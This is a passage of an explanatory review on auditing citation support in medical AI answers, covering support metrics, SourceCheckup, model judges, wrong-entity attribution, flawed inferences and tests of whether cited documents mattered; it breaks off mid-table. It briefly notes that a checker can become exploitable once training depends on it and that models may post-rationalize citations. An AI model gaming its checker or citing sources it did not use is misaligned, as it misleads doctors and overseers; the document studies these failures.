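Suppose a response makes ten claims and cites sources for eight of them, and the sources support six of those eight. Citation precision is 6/8 = 75%, but only 6/10 = 60% of all claims have support. The response as a whole fails because four claims have no support.

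Precision alone can mislead, since a system can raise it by citing sources for fewer claims. A response that makes ten claims and cites a source only for the safest one can have a precision of 100% and a supported share of 10%. Zhang and colleagues found that, among claims with an accurate quote, 36% of GPT-4.1-mini's and 38% of Claude Opus 5's were fully supported. As a share of all claims, the figures were 13% and 37%. The gap is wider because GPT-4.1-mini left most of its claims without an accurate quote.

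The share of fully supported answers falls quickly as answers get longer. If each of ten claims independently has a 95% chance of being supported, the chance that all ten are supported is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

| Chance of support per claim | 5 claims | 10 claims | 20 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

A low whole-response score may therefore reflect long answers rather than careless citing, so comparing systems on this score makes little sense without also giving the number of claims per response. The score is still useful to a doctor, who has to decide whether to trust an entire answer.

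### SourceCheckup

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) automated the whole audit with SourceCheckup, which they published in *Nature Communications* as *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. The 2024 version describes the pipeline in detail:

1. GPT-4 writes a question from a medical web page. The pages came from the Mayo Clinic's site for patients, UpToDate's reference for doctors, and r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where the public asks doctors questions.
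2. The model under test answers the question and lists web addresses as sources.
3. GPT-4 splits the answer into statements, and a program downloads the pages.
4. GPT-4 compares every statement with every page. A statement counts as supported if at least one page supports it.

Some answers put all their links at the end, so comparing every statement with every source avoids having to guess which source belongs to which statement. This is also lenient, because a statement gets credit even if the page that supports it was cited for something else.

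Three doctors tested the judge, GPT-4, on 284 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4 agreed with individual doctors about 85% of the time, which is also how often the doctors agreed with each other on average, so it did roughly as well as another doctor would have. It agreed with the majority of the doctors 88% of the time, but that figure isn't quite comparable with the doctors' 85%, because a majority verdict is more reliable than one doctor's. The test pairs came only from Mayo Clinic and Reddit questions, and the more technical UpToDate questions may be harder to judge.

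The doctors also reviewed 110 statements that GPT-4 had judged unsupported, and confirmed 105 of them. That is good evidence that GPT-4 was usually right when it judged a statement unsupported, but this review didn't measure how often it accepted unsupported statements.

The 2024 version tested five models on 1,200 questions.

| Model | Web addresses that worked | Statements with support | Responses with full support |
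|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99% | 69% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 69% | 42% | 23% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62% | 25% | 14% |
| Mistral Medium | 54% | 22% | 12% |
| Gemini Pro | 41% | 14% | 8% |

The published version covered seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 statement-source pairs, with similar results. Between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources, and about 30% of statements from GPT-4o with web search were unsupported. The scores are out of date because newer models have replaced all the ones in the table, but the method and some of the patterns are still useful.

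Unsupported statements cluster in certain responses. GPT-4 with search made about 6.2 statements per response. If each had independently had a 69% chance of support, only about 10% of responses would have been fully supported, but 54% were. This is partly because over 20% of its responses gave no sources, so every statement in them failed. A calculation that assumes claims are independent is therefore only a rough guide, and it's worth an auditor checking whether a few bad responses account for most of the failures.

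A response can also say more than its sources do. Of the working pages that GPT-4 with search cited, only 4% supported none of its statements, compared with 44% to 68% for the models without search. But it cited only 1.7 working pages per response. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes a case where the model recommended a first shock of 360 joules from a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current in one direction. The cited source discussed only biphasic defibrillators, which send it in both directions. This error resembles wrong-entity attribution, but it involves devices instead of drugs.

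Support also depended on the kind of question. GPT-4 with search cited sources that fully supported nearly 80% of its responses to Mayo Clinic questions but only about 30% of its responses to Reddit questions. Wu and colleagues point out that a single page can often answer a Mayo Clinic question, while Reddit questions are more open-ended and may contain false premises. The test design may also have widened the gap, because GPT-4 wrote each Mayo Clinic question from a page that the search could then find. An audit that uses only questions written from the system's own documents will probably make the system look better than it is.

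### Real references are not enough

Much of the research on medical citations stops at step 2, checking only whether the references exist. In *Enhancing Large Language Models with Domain-specific Retrieval Augment Generation*, Gilson, Ai and colleagues (2024) also had the answers rated. They gave GPT-3.5 a collection of about 70,000 documents on eye disease and asked it 100 questions from a public forum run by ophthalmologists. They checked up to three references per answer, and ten doctors and medical students rated the answers to 30 of the questions without knowing which answers had used retrieval.

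| Measure | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct references | 20.6% | 54.5% |
| Real references with minor errors | 34.1% | 26.7% |
| Invented references | 45.3% | 18.8% |
| Use of evidence, rated 1 to 5 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| Accuracy, rated 1 to 5 | 3.52 | 3.23 |
| Completeness, rated 1 to 5 | 3.47 | 3.27 |

Retrieval thus much improved the references, but the answers got slightly worse. The drop in accuracy was statistically significant (*p* = 0.03), while the drop in completeness could be due to chance (*p* = 0.17). Gilson and colleagues attribute the losses to irrelevant documents, which agrees with what Kim and colleagues' experts found in a later pipeline. Checking only the references would have missed the drop in accuracy.

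GPT-3.5 also made poor use of the retrieved documents. Of the 277 references it gave with retrieval, only 173 came from the ten documents the search supplied. Those 173 had an average rank of 4.9, close to the 5.5 expected from random choice, so the model hardly favoured the highest-ranked documents. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and its rate of invented references is weak evidence about current products.

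In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) audited OpenEvidence, a current search-based tool for doctors. They gave it 150 prompts, checked all 4,979 citations it returned, and could not confirm any as fabricated. If even one in 1,000 had been invented, an audit of this size would very probably have found some. A system that retrieves its references can copy their details from a database instead of generating them from memory, which may explain the result.

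A general chatbot did much worse in another recent audit. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* examined 2,736 references on bone and joint surgery. About 7% were fabricated, and fewer than half were correct in every detail. The two audits used different questions, so the comparison is rough.

Lotan and colleagues state that they did not test whether the references support OpenEvidence's claims, so their result rules out one kind of failure but leaves the support rate unknown. A smaller study, *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, traced all 47 of OpenEvidence's citations to real sources but also did not check whether those sources support the claims.

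A system can pass a check for invented references and still cite papers that do not support its claims. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test built from unsolved biomedical research questions, used a model to judge whether the cited paper supported the claim in 4,649 citations that led to real papers. The papers fully supported the claim in 37% of cases, partly supported it in 47% and did not support it in 16%. Unsolved questions are harder than most clinical ones, so these rates may not apply to a tool such as OpenEvidence.

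### Exact quotes from current models

An auditor has less to read if the system quotes the sentence it relies on for each claim. Zhang and colleagues tested 14 mostly recent models on this task, using 222 questions that GPT-4o-mini had written from four guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. Every model received the same retrieved sections, with instructions to follow each claim with a short quote and the section it came from. A program then checked that the quote appeared in that section, allowing for formatting differences and an ellipsis in the middle. A model judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, assessed whether the quote supported the claim.

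All the figures here are shares of each model's claims.

| Model | With a citation | With an accurate quote | Fully supported by the quote | Fully supported after adding missing text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100.0% | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
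| Kimi K3 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.6% | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

The larger models almost never invented a quote, but a real quote often supported only part of the claim. In most of these cases, the claim included a detail that the quote didn't, such as the week to start aspirin. Less often, models applied a recommendation to a wider group of patients or made it sound stronger than the guideline did, and changing "may" to "should" can change what a doctor does. Claims very rarely contradicted their quotes.

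Longer claims had less support, and Claude Opus 5 wrote more long sentences than GPT-5.4. Length explains only part of the difference in support between the two models, because Claude Opus 5 also scored lower on claims of similar length.

For the right-hand column, the judge searched for the missing evidence in the sections that the model had received. It found enough to complete the support for 316 of Claude Opus 5's 658 claims. This suggests that many of the details were in the guidelines and the model quoted too little. A builder could run the same search before showing the answer and add the missing quotes. This column is less certain than the others, though, because the judge both searched for the evidence and decided that it was sufficient.

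Zhang and colleagues also changed the prompt to require quotes that support every point of a claim. Support improved for most models, but a gap remained. They describe their setup as close to the best case, because the guidelines contained an answer to every question.

### Labelling each step of a rationale

A support rate shows how often a rationale fails, but not why. Khan, Rodriguez and Queudot (2026), in *Reason and Verify*, propose a more detailed diagnosis. Their system works like this:

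1. A lexical search finds 20 PubMed abstracts, and a second model keeps the best five. If these match the question poorly, GPT-4o rewrites the query and the system searches again.
2. Llama-3-8B breaks the question into smaller claims and writes a rationale. For each claim, it cites the passage and, where possible, the exact span of text that supports it.
3. A program splits the rationale into single statements, cutting at sentence ends, list marks and words such as "because" and "however".
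4. GPT-4o gives each statement one of eight labels.

| Label | Meaning | Raises the score | Cited text supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, explicit | The documents state it | yes | yes |
| Correct, implicit | It follows from the documents | yes | yes |
| Correct, additional | It uses the documents accurately and adds true details from elsewhere | yes | partly |
| Correct, missing | It is true, but the cited documents are irrelevant | yes | no |
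| Incorrect, false | The documents contradict it | no | no |
| Incorrect, deviating | It is off topic | no | no |
| Incorrect, illogical | It contradicts itself or breaks the rules of logic or science | no | no |
| Incorrect, missing | It is wrong, and the cited documents are irrelevant | no | no |

The labels help a builder decide what to fix. Many "missing" labels suggest a problem with the search or the choice of citations, while many "false" labels mean the model had the right documents but misread them. The spans let a reviewer go straight to the relevant words instead of reading the whole abstract.

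The overall score is less useful. For a rationale *R* with *n* statements, it is

Faith(*R*) = (1/*n*) Σ *I*ⱼ,

where *I*ⱼ is 1 if statement *j* has any of the four "correct" labels and 0 otherwise. This gives full credit for "correct, missing", even though the definition of that label is that the cited documents provide no support. Suppose a rationale has ten statements, of which six are explicit, one is additional, two are "correct, missing" and one is false. It scores 0.9, but the documents fully support only six of the ten. The score is closer to a measure of truth than of support. Someone who uses these labels could count only the explicit and implicit ones.

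Asking for a rationale raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.8% on BioASQ and from 70.0% to 73.0% on PubMedQA without its abstracts. It is much less clear whether the rationales were well supported, because the paper's only faithfulness scores come from a pilot with four examples. GPT-4o's scores averaged 0.94, while the two human annotators' scores averaged 0.85 and 0.65. On one example, GPT-4o gave 0.93 and the humans gave 0.75 and 0.30. In the described method, the model uses only the retrieved passages, but the printed prompt allows it to answer from its own knowledge if the documents aren't useful.

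### How far to trust a model judge

Most of these audits use a language model as the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 studies that used such judges for many medical tasks, including checking clinical notes and advice to patients. In the 13 studies whose agreement rates it compares, the judges agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%.

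Raw agreement can be flattering. If 90% of claims have support, a judge that accepts everything will agree with the experts 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The judge that accepts everything gets a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1. Across ten studies, Li and colleagues found values from 0.59 to 0.88. One study had 80% raw agreement but a kappa of just 0.59.

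Judges tend to do better on narrow tasks with clear rules, and checking a claim against a short quote is among the narrowest. Zhang and colleagues had two team members label 70 cases without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge's kappa was 0.86 with one and 0.81 with the other, about the same as the 0.85 between the two people. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), which isn't specific to medicine, reports kappa values from 0.79 to 0.88 for GPT-4o-mini on five ways of classifying citations.

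Longer and vaguer claims are harder to check. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers checked claims from long generated reports and agreed with the judge only 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge accepted a claim that the researchers did not. Agreement rose to 75% after they excluded one system whose claims were confusing. In both this study and the four-example pilot, the errors tended towards accepting unsupported claims, which is more dangerous in medicine than rejecting supported ones.

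Lenient errors also hide differences between systems. Let *s* be the true share of supported claims, *a* the share of supported claims that the judge accepts, and *b* the share of unsupported claims that it wrongly accepts. The audit will report

*r* = *as* + *b*(1 − *s*).

Suppose the judge accepts 95% of supported claims (*a* = 0.95) and 20% of unsupported ones (*b* = 0.20). A system with true support of 60% then scores 65%, and one with 30% scores 42.5%, so the judge overstates support by 5 points for the first and 12.5 for the second. If *a* and *b* have been measured, the true support rate *s* can be estimated from the judge's score *r* as *s* = (*r* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*). Measuring *b* requires enough unsupported claims. If only 5% of claims are unsupported, a random sample of 200 will contain about ten, so the sample should include extra claims that the judge rejected or that were difficult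 for it to assess, with the results weighted to correct for the oversampling.

A judge may also miss the same errors as the model it checks, especially if both come from the same family. *OpenBioRQ* used two judges, a GLM model and Claude Opus. The GLM judge was stricter than Opus on citations from Qwen and DeepSeek but more lenient on those from GLM-5.1, rejecting 57% where Opus rejected 65%. This could be favouritism, but the gap is only about eight of GLM-5.1's 97 citations. Zhang and colleagues looked for the same effect with two other judges and found no sign of it. Using a judge from another developer is still a simple precaution.

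It also helps to give the judge as little as possible besides the claim and the cited text. Even then, it may accept a true claim based on its training rather than the cited text. A builder can test for this by pairing true claims with irrelevant passages and counting how many the judge accepts. A judge that scores well on standard tests may still be unreliable, since Ji and colleagues found that an accurate checker could become useless or exploitable once training depended on it.

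Small specialised checkers make large audits practical. *Med-V1* (2026) applied a model with three billion parameters to the citations in clinical practice guidelines. Experts then confirmed 32 cases in which the cited article contradicted the guideline's statement. Having people review what the checker flags is sensible, but it can't find the errors that the checker missed. The result also shows that guidelines written by people contain bad citations, so human-written text isn't automatically a reliable standard for comparison.

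### Measures that can't be compared

*Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*) reviewed 157 studies of medical RAG. Almost three quarters of them (116) did not check whether the evidence supported the output.

| What the studies reported | Number |
|---|---|
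| Some check of the output against the retrieved evidence | 41 of 157 |
| A check of individual claims, sentences or citations | 22 of 157 |
| Whether citations are real, accurate and supportive | 12 of 157 |
| How the system handles conflicting evidence | 9 of 157 |
| Agreement between raters, where people rated the output | 26 of 94 |
| A safeguard against bias, where a model was the judge | 15 of 41 |

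The studies that did check whether sources supported claims often used the same term for different measures. Zhao and colleagues found that "grounding", "faithfulness", "citation correctness" and "hallucination" overlapped in meaning, and that some hallucination scores combined unsupported claims with false ones, omissions and misplaced confidence. The studies also differed in how much text they judged at once. Twenty judged whole answers, where a single unsupported dose can go unnoticed in an otherwise good response.

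Even a careful audit can produce very different support rates from the same responses. For Claude Opus 5, Zhang and colleagues could legitimately have reported that 98% of claims had at least partial support, that 37% had full support from the quotes, or that 85% had full support once the judge had searched the surrounding sections. A support rate means little unless the report also states what counted as a claim, whether the total included uncited claims, how much of each source the judge read, and how partial support was counted.

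## Errors that a support check misses

A response can pass a support check and still mislead if the cited text is about a different drug or kind of patient, or if the conclusion doesn't follow from the text. These errors are hard to notice because every citation is real and every figure matches its source.

### Evidence about the wrong drug

Wrong-entity attribution means presenting real evidence about one drug or disease as evidence about another. Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026) named this error "deceptive grounding" in their paper of that title and measured how often it occurs. They point out that a response with this error can have no hallucinations, a near-perfect faithfulness score and only real citations.

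Suppose a doctor asks whether ertugliflozin, a diabetes drug, prevents heart attacks and strokes. The search finds nothing useful on ertugliflozin but returns a passage on a related drug, empagliflozin, and the model cites it:

- Passage: "In a trial of patients with type 2 diabetes and cardiovascular disease, empagliflozin reduced major cardiovascular events by 14% compared with placebo."
- Response: "In a trial of patients with type 2 diabetes and cardiovascular disease, treatment reduced major cardiovascular events by 14% compared with placebo."

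| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is the source real? | Pass | The search returned it |
| Does it support the description of the patients? | Pass | Both texts describe the same patients |
| Does it support the size of the effect? | Pass | Both texts give 14% compared with placebo |
| Is it about the drug in the question? | Fail | It is about empagliflozin |

The doctor will read "treatment" as ertugliflozin, so the response credits the drug with a benefit that wasn't found in its own large trial. In that trial, 11.9% of patients on the drug had a major cardiovascular event, and the same percentage had one on placebo.

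The support check passes here because the claim doesn't name a drug. If the response had said "ertugliflozin reduced major cardiovascular events by 14%", a careful checker should have rejected it. Part of the problem is how an audit splits a response into claims, because a claim can lose its subject when a program separates it from the question. Some tools try to prevent this. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses MedScore, which writes each claim so that it keeps its context. But the missing subject has to come from the question, because a program that took it from the cited passage would write "empagliflozin" and approve the claim.

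### How often it happens

Caruzzo and colleagues tested 13 models on a factorial benchmark, which varies several conditions independently to separate their effects. Under the hardest conditions, the models made the error in 8% to 87% of cases. The rate reached 86.7% among models with extra training on medical or biomedical text, and the researchers conclude that specialisation makes the problem worse. A builder can't assume that a medical model is less prone to this error. These rates come from conditions chosen to provoke the error, so they are a poor guide to how often it occurs in normal use.

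The researchers also ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributes. When they removed the entity-specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents, wrong-entity attribution disappeared, but the models invented evidence instead. In the ertugliflozin example, deleting the empagliflozin passage would stop the model from borrowing its 14%, but the model might then make up a figure. A system that filters out documents on related drugs must therefore also be able to reply that it found no evidence on the drug in question.

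Current products differ greatly in how often they decline to answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) compares three commercial RAG systems on general questions, including 54 trials that asked about information missing from the documents. Google's Gemini answered in 53 of these trials, OpenAI's system in 12 and CustomGPT.ai in 9. Retrieving text also did not ensure a correct answer. On ordinary questions, 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers cited sources, and Gemini had retrieved text for all of its wrong answers.

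Models also apply facts about one drug to a related one when they have no documents. *What's in a Name?* (2026) examined 70 responses in which models treated invented drugs as real. In 31% of them, every claim was traceable to a real drug, and another 47% mixed such claims with made-up ones. Often the model had mistaken the invented name for another name of a real drug. The study is about how models use parts of drug names as shortcuts, and real names can lead to the same mistake. For example, ertugliflozin and empagliflozin both end in "-gliflozin" because they belong to the same class.

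Caruzzo and colleagues also measured the error in a deployed RAG system, using 740 drug-disease pairs. It occurred in 7.8% of all pairs (about 58) and in 13.6% of those involving recently approved drugs. New drugs have few documents of their own, so a search is more likely to return text on older related drugs, which probably explains the higher rate. This complicates the argument that medical systems need retrieval because models haven't learned about new drugs. Those drugs need retrieval most, but the evidence retrieved for them is also the most likely to be about something else. These figures describe only one system and could change a lot with a different collection or search tool.

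### Checking the entity

The remedy that Caruzzo and colleagues tested is to verify that the cited evidence applies to the entity in the question. A builder could do this in four steps:

1. Take the drug and the disease from the question.
2. For each citation, identify the drug and disease that the cited result is about. A passage may mention others in passing.
3. Compare the two pairs, using a drug database to match brand names with generic ones.
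4. If they differ, reject the claim or rewrite it so that it names the drug that the researchers studied.

The rewritten claim in the example would be that the search found no evidence for ertugliflozin, but that empagliflozin, a related drug, reduced these events by 14%. That is honest and may still help the doctor. The names in step 3 should come from a database because a model might treat the names of two different drugs as synonyms, as happened with the invented drugs.

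Caruzzo and colleagues report a precision of 97.0% and a recall of 98.7% for their check, measured against human labels and corrected for how they chose the sample. At the deployed system's error rate, 1,000 responses would contain 78 errors. If the precision holds at that rate, the check would find 77 of them and raise about two false alarms.

But precision depends on how common the error is. If half of the responses in a test contain it, a check with 97.0% precision and 98.7% recall wrongly flags about 3% of the sound responses. On a system where 7.8% of responses contain the error, the same check would flag about 105 of every 1,000 responses, and 77 of those would be real errors, a precision of only 73%. The check would still be useful, since a person can review 105 responses much faster than 1,000, but anyone who adopts it should measure its precision again on their own system.

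According to Caruzzo and colleagues, no existing evaluation framework included such a check in July 2026. *VERITYGATE*, a framework published in October 2026 for text that models write from structured evidence, has a separate test for entities. The test uses an allow-list, so it can catch a name that isn't in the evidence, but it is a weaker safeguard than checking what each result is about. If the evidence compares two drugs, both names are on the list, and a model could swap their results without triggering the test. A Claude Sonnet model made no entity errors in 150 responses after one round of repairs, but those responses could still contain swapped results.

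### Population, dose and outcome

A passage can be about the right drug and still not apply to the question.

| What differs | The question | The cited evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Is the drug safe in pregnancy? | A trial in men and non-pregnant women |
| Dose | Does 10 mg a day work? | A trial of 25 mg a day |
| Comparator | Is it better than the usual drug? | A trial against placebo |
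| Outcome | Does it prevent heart attacks? | A trial that measured cholesterol |

Extending the entity check to these details would make sense, but this is an inference from the evidence on drugs and diseases. Caruzzo and colleagues' precision and recall figures cover only the entity, and the other details are probably harder to check because they are matters of degree.

People who judge evidence already make such comparisons separately. *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), a study of medical fact-checking, had annotators rate whether an abstract's population, intervention and outcomes were relevant to a claim, and then whether the abstract could verify it. In one example, the claim is about patients with laryngopharyngeal reflux, in which stomach contents reach the throat. An abstract on patients with that condition can serve as direct evidence. An abstract on gastro-oesophageal reflux,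 a related condition, can't verify the claim even if everything else matches, and one on healthy people has no relevant population. A middle category for related evidence that can't verify the claim would suit an automatic check, because a system could then show that evidence with a warning instead of discarding it.

Checking doses also requires arithmetic. Huang and colleagues give the example of a claim that adults may take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours, where the source gives the dose as 5 to 10 mg per kilogram of body weight. The source supports the claim for a 70 kg adult, whose range is 350 to 700 mg. For a 20 kg child, the range is 100 to 200 mg, so 400 mg is twice the maximum. A program that only matched numbers would reject the correct claim about adults, while one that only matched drug names would accept 400 mg for the child.

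A model can also change the population a claim covers by leaving out a few words. For example, it can turn "in this trial, 60% of older men improved" into "the drug helps patients", which is no longer limited to the men in the trial. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) calls it algorithmic overgeneralization when a summary draws a broad conclusion that the original text didn't. Even changing "the drug reduced pain" to "the drug reduces pain" can do this, because the present tense suggests that the result holds beyond the people studied. A support check that ignores tense and missing qualifiers will pass the broader claim along with the original.

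These problems occur in tools that doctors use. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026), a news article from the UW School of Pharmacy, describes a study in which pharmacist Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues examined OpenEvidence's advice on medications. The tool gave wrong dosing recommendations for a heart drug and answered a question about managing miscarriage by summarising research that didn't apply. The same tool passed Lotan and colleagues' check for invented references. The pharmacy study found individual errors, so it can't show how common they are.

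A strict check of every detail might leave little evidence. Huang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 judge retrieved passages on five qualities, rating separately whether a passage matched the entity and whether it matched the clinical scope, such as pregnant women or children. Only 14.5% of the passages from their best search tool met all five standards, compared with 2% from MedCPT. Finding evidence with the right scope was one of the main remaining difficulties. To be accurate, a system with a strict check would therefore often have to say that it has only indirect evidence.

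### Wrong conclusions from the right passage

A model sometimes draws the wrong conclusion from a passage about the right drug and the right patients. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) has an example from a trial without a comparison group, in which 8 of 20 wounds had healed over by day 14. If a response reports this accurately but adds that the treatment caused the healing, that conclusion doesn't follow, because some of the wounds might have healed without treatment.

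All but one of the models in that study scored above 95% on a test of the background knowledge needed to judge such causal claims, including this principle. When the models had to apply that knowledge, their average accuracy was 49%, and the best result was 77%. A high score on a knowledge test is therefore weak evidence that a model will read a trial correctly. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

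*Condition-Gated Reasoning for Context-Dependent Biomedical Question Answering* (2026) describes two errors that a model made even though the search had found the reference answer. In one, the question was which scan is best for a pregnant woman with a suspected blood clot in the lung, given that she should receive less radiation. The reference answer was a V/Q scan, which exposes her to less radiation than a CT scan. The model chose MRI, which uses no ionizing radiation but isn't the standard choice because it is less sensitive and less widely available. The model satisfied the condition about radiation but ignored the others in the question.

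The other example shows how hard it is to grade inferences. Rifampin, a tuberculosis drug, interacts with certain HIV drugs, so doctors replace it with rifabutin. According to the paper, the question asked which drug should be replaced. The model answered rifampin, which the paper counts as an error because the reference answer is rifabutin. But rifampin is the right answer to the question as described, so the mistake is in the answer key unless the original wording was different.

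In *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (2025), a radiologist reviewed a search system's errors and found that models commonly misused good evidence in two ways. They defaulted to a familiar diagnosis without checking every detail in the text, or they failed to combine several correct findings into one diagnosis. The radiologist also found correct answers that made no meaningful use of the retrieved text.

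### CARE-RAG

Potluri, Rasgon and colleagues (2025), in *CARE-RAG*, tried to measure how well models reason from the right evidence. They used guidelines for Written Exposure Therapy, a short treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder in which patients write about their trauma. Their 33 questions consist of 18 multiple-choice, 10 yes/no and 5 open questions. Each comes with three sets of passages, for a total of 99 tests:

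- Correct context: three guideline passages that support the answer.
- Noisy context: the same three, mixed with passages that look relevant but aren't.
- Misleading context: related passages from the guidelines, without the ones that contain the answer. (Tests with deliberately false passages are a separate matter.)

The model had to answer and give its reasoning. A judge model then rated, from 0 to 1, how confident it was that the supplied context supported the reasoning. The table shows some of the results.

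| Model | Multiple choice | Yes/no | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 60% | 0.903 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 70% | 0.870 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 80% | 0.839 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 80% | 0.785 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 50% | 0.773 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 94.4% | 87.5% | 0.745 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 22.2% | 0% | 0.882 |

Potluri and colleagues say they tested 20 models but list results for 18. Of those, 13 answered every multiple-choice question correctly, with reasoning scores from 0.773 to 0.903. The researchers conclude that models often reach the right answer with reasoning that isn't grounded in the context.

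The data are too weak to establish that. Accuracy is the share of correct answers, while the reasoning score is a judge's confidence, so 0.87 doesn't mean that 13% of the reasoning was wrong. The two measures may not cover the same questions. The results table labels the reasoning score as covering all questions, but according to its caption the score covers only the five open ones. If the caption is right, the scores can't show whether the reasoning behind the multiple-choice answers was sound. The model in the bottom row also has by far the worst answers but one of the better reasoning scores, which is odd.

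The paper doesn't give separate scores for the three contexts either, although the study was designed to compare them. This matters for the reasoning score in particular, because when the passages are misleading, a model that follows them closely scores high for support, while one that correctly answers from memory scores low. An average over all three contexts would therefore mix good and bad behaviour.

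The set is also very small. A model that answers 18 out of 18 questions correctly could still have a true error rate of up to about 15%, at the usual 95% confidence limit. There are only ten yes/no questions, so each answer changes the score by ten percentage points. Scores such as 87.5% are impossible with ten questions, so some models probably answered only eight. The researchers acknowledge that their judge may be biased and that few experts took part.

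The comments from the two clinicians who reviewed the results are more useful than the scores. Many models said that a therapist may give feedback on the patient's writing in the first session. Therapists typically don't give specific feedback on the writing, but they may comment on how long the patient wrote or whether the handwriting was legible. A model could cite the guideline accurately and still misjudge which comments a therapist may make. The clinicians add that a model might fail this question on a test but give suitable feedback in a real session.

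### A larger test with the same evidence

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence of the gap. A systematic review collects the studies on a medical question and draws a conclusion from all of them. The researchers took 284 questions from 100 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation known for careful reviews, and gave 24 models the studies that the reviewers had used, so the models didn't have to search.

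Each question asked whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. A model could also answer that the effect was uncertain or that there weren't enough data. One question asked whether closing a hole in the heart with a device prevents more strokes than medication does, and the reviewers had found no difference. A study of the right drug and outcome didn't settle a question if it compared the drug with something other than the second treatment in the question.

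The best model, DeepSeek V3, agreed with the reviewers on 62.4% of the questions (95% confidence interval 56% to 68%). Accuracy was higher when the reviewers had rated the evidence as more certain and when more of the individual studies supported the final answer. Models thus did worst when the studies were conflicting or weak, and weighing such studies is the main reason to consult a review. Polzak and colleagues found that all the models lacked scepticism towards low-quality findings. Reasoning models weren't consistently better, and training on medical knowledge lowered accuracy.

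These results show that having the right documents isn't enough, but they don't show where the models went wrong. The grading covered only the chosen option, so a wrong answer could come from misreading a number, trusting a weak study or combining sound findings badly. For 215 of the 329 articles, the models had only the abstract, although annotators had checked that the material was sufficient to answer each question. Some models may have seen the published reviews in training, which would inflate their scores. All 24 models are from 2025 or earlier.

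### Catching bad inferences automatically

Huang and colleagues tested whether a stronger checker would catch these mistakes, using long answers about mental health and pregnancy care in which clinicians had marked the factual errors. For each claim, their system retrieved ten passages, and a model judged whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was missing. Unlike a citation audit, this system searches for its own evidence, so it may find documents that contradict a claim.

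A support check with GPT-5.4 as the judge and the best search tool caught only 25.6% of the errors that clinicians had marked in a double-checked subset. Recall was the same at the lowest and highest reasoning settings, though the highest used eight times as many reasoning tokens. Searching Google instead of a fixed collection lowered recall.

The judge makes inference errors of its own. When the researchers examined the reasoning of six judges, GPT-5.4's most common error was concluding more than the evidence justified (inferential overreach), which occurred in 6.4% of cases. The rate for Qwen3.6-27B was 12.8%.

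When Huang and colleagues also counted claims with missing or conflicting evidence as errors, recall rose to 55.8%, with a precision of 47.1%. The system still missed 44% of the errors, and more than half of its flags were false alarms. Huang and colleagues recommend sending uncertain, high-stakes cases to a medical expert. But the errors in this section often come with apparently good evidence, so a checker may not mark them as uncertain. It would be sensible to also give experts a random sample of the claims that passed, especially those that recommend a treatment or a dose.

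## Testing whether the answer depended on the cited source

A system can cite a passage about the right drug, draw a sound conclusion from it, and still have taken the answer from memory. Reading the response won't reveal this, because a faithful citation and a post-rationalized one can be identical, as in the scurvy example. Testing whether the document mattered requires changing the model's input and checking whether the response changes.

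### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested citations by copying a few words from one place to another:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved documents and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a short cited statement, usually two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a document that the model didn't cite for it.
3. The model answers again with the altered document in its input.
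4. The researchers check whether the model now cites the altered document for that statement.

Because the copied words add almost no information, a model that cites the document it used is unlikely to switch its citation, but one that looks for matching words after choosing an answer may well do so. The researchers tested this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere developed and trained for RAG. The questions were general ones that Wikipedia can answer.

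| Document that received the words | Model cited it for the statement |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document cited for something else | 55% |
| A document judged relevant but not cited | 57% |

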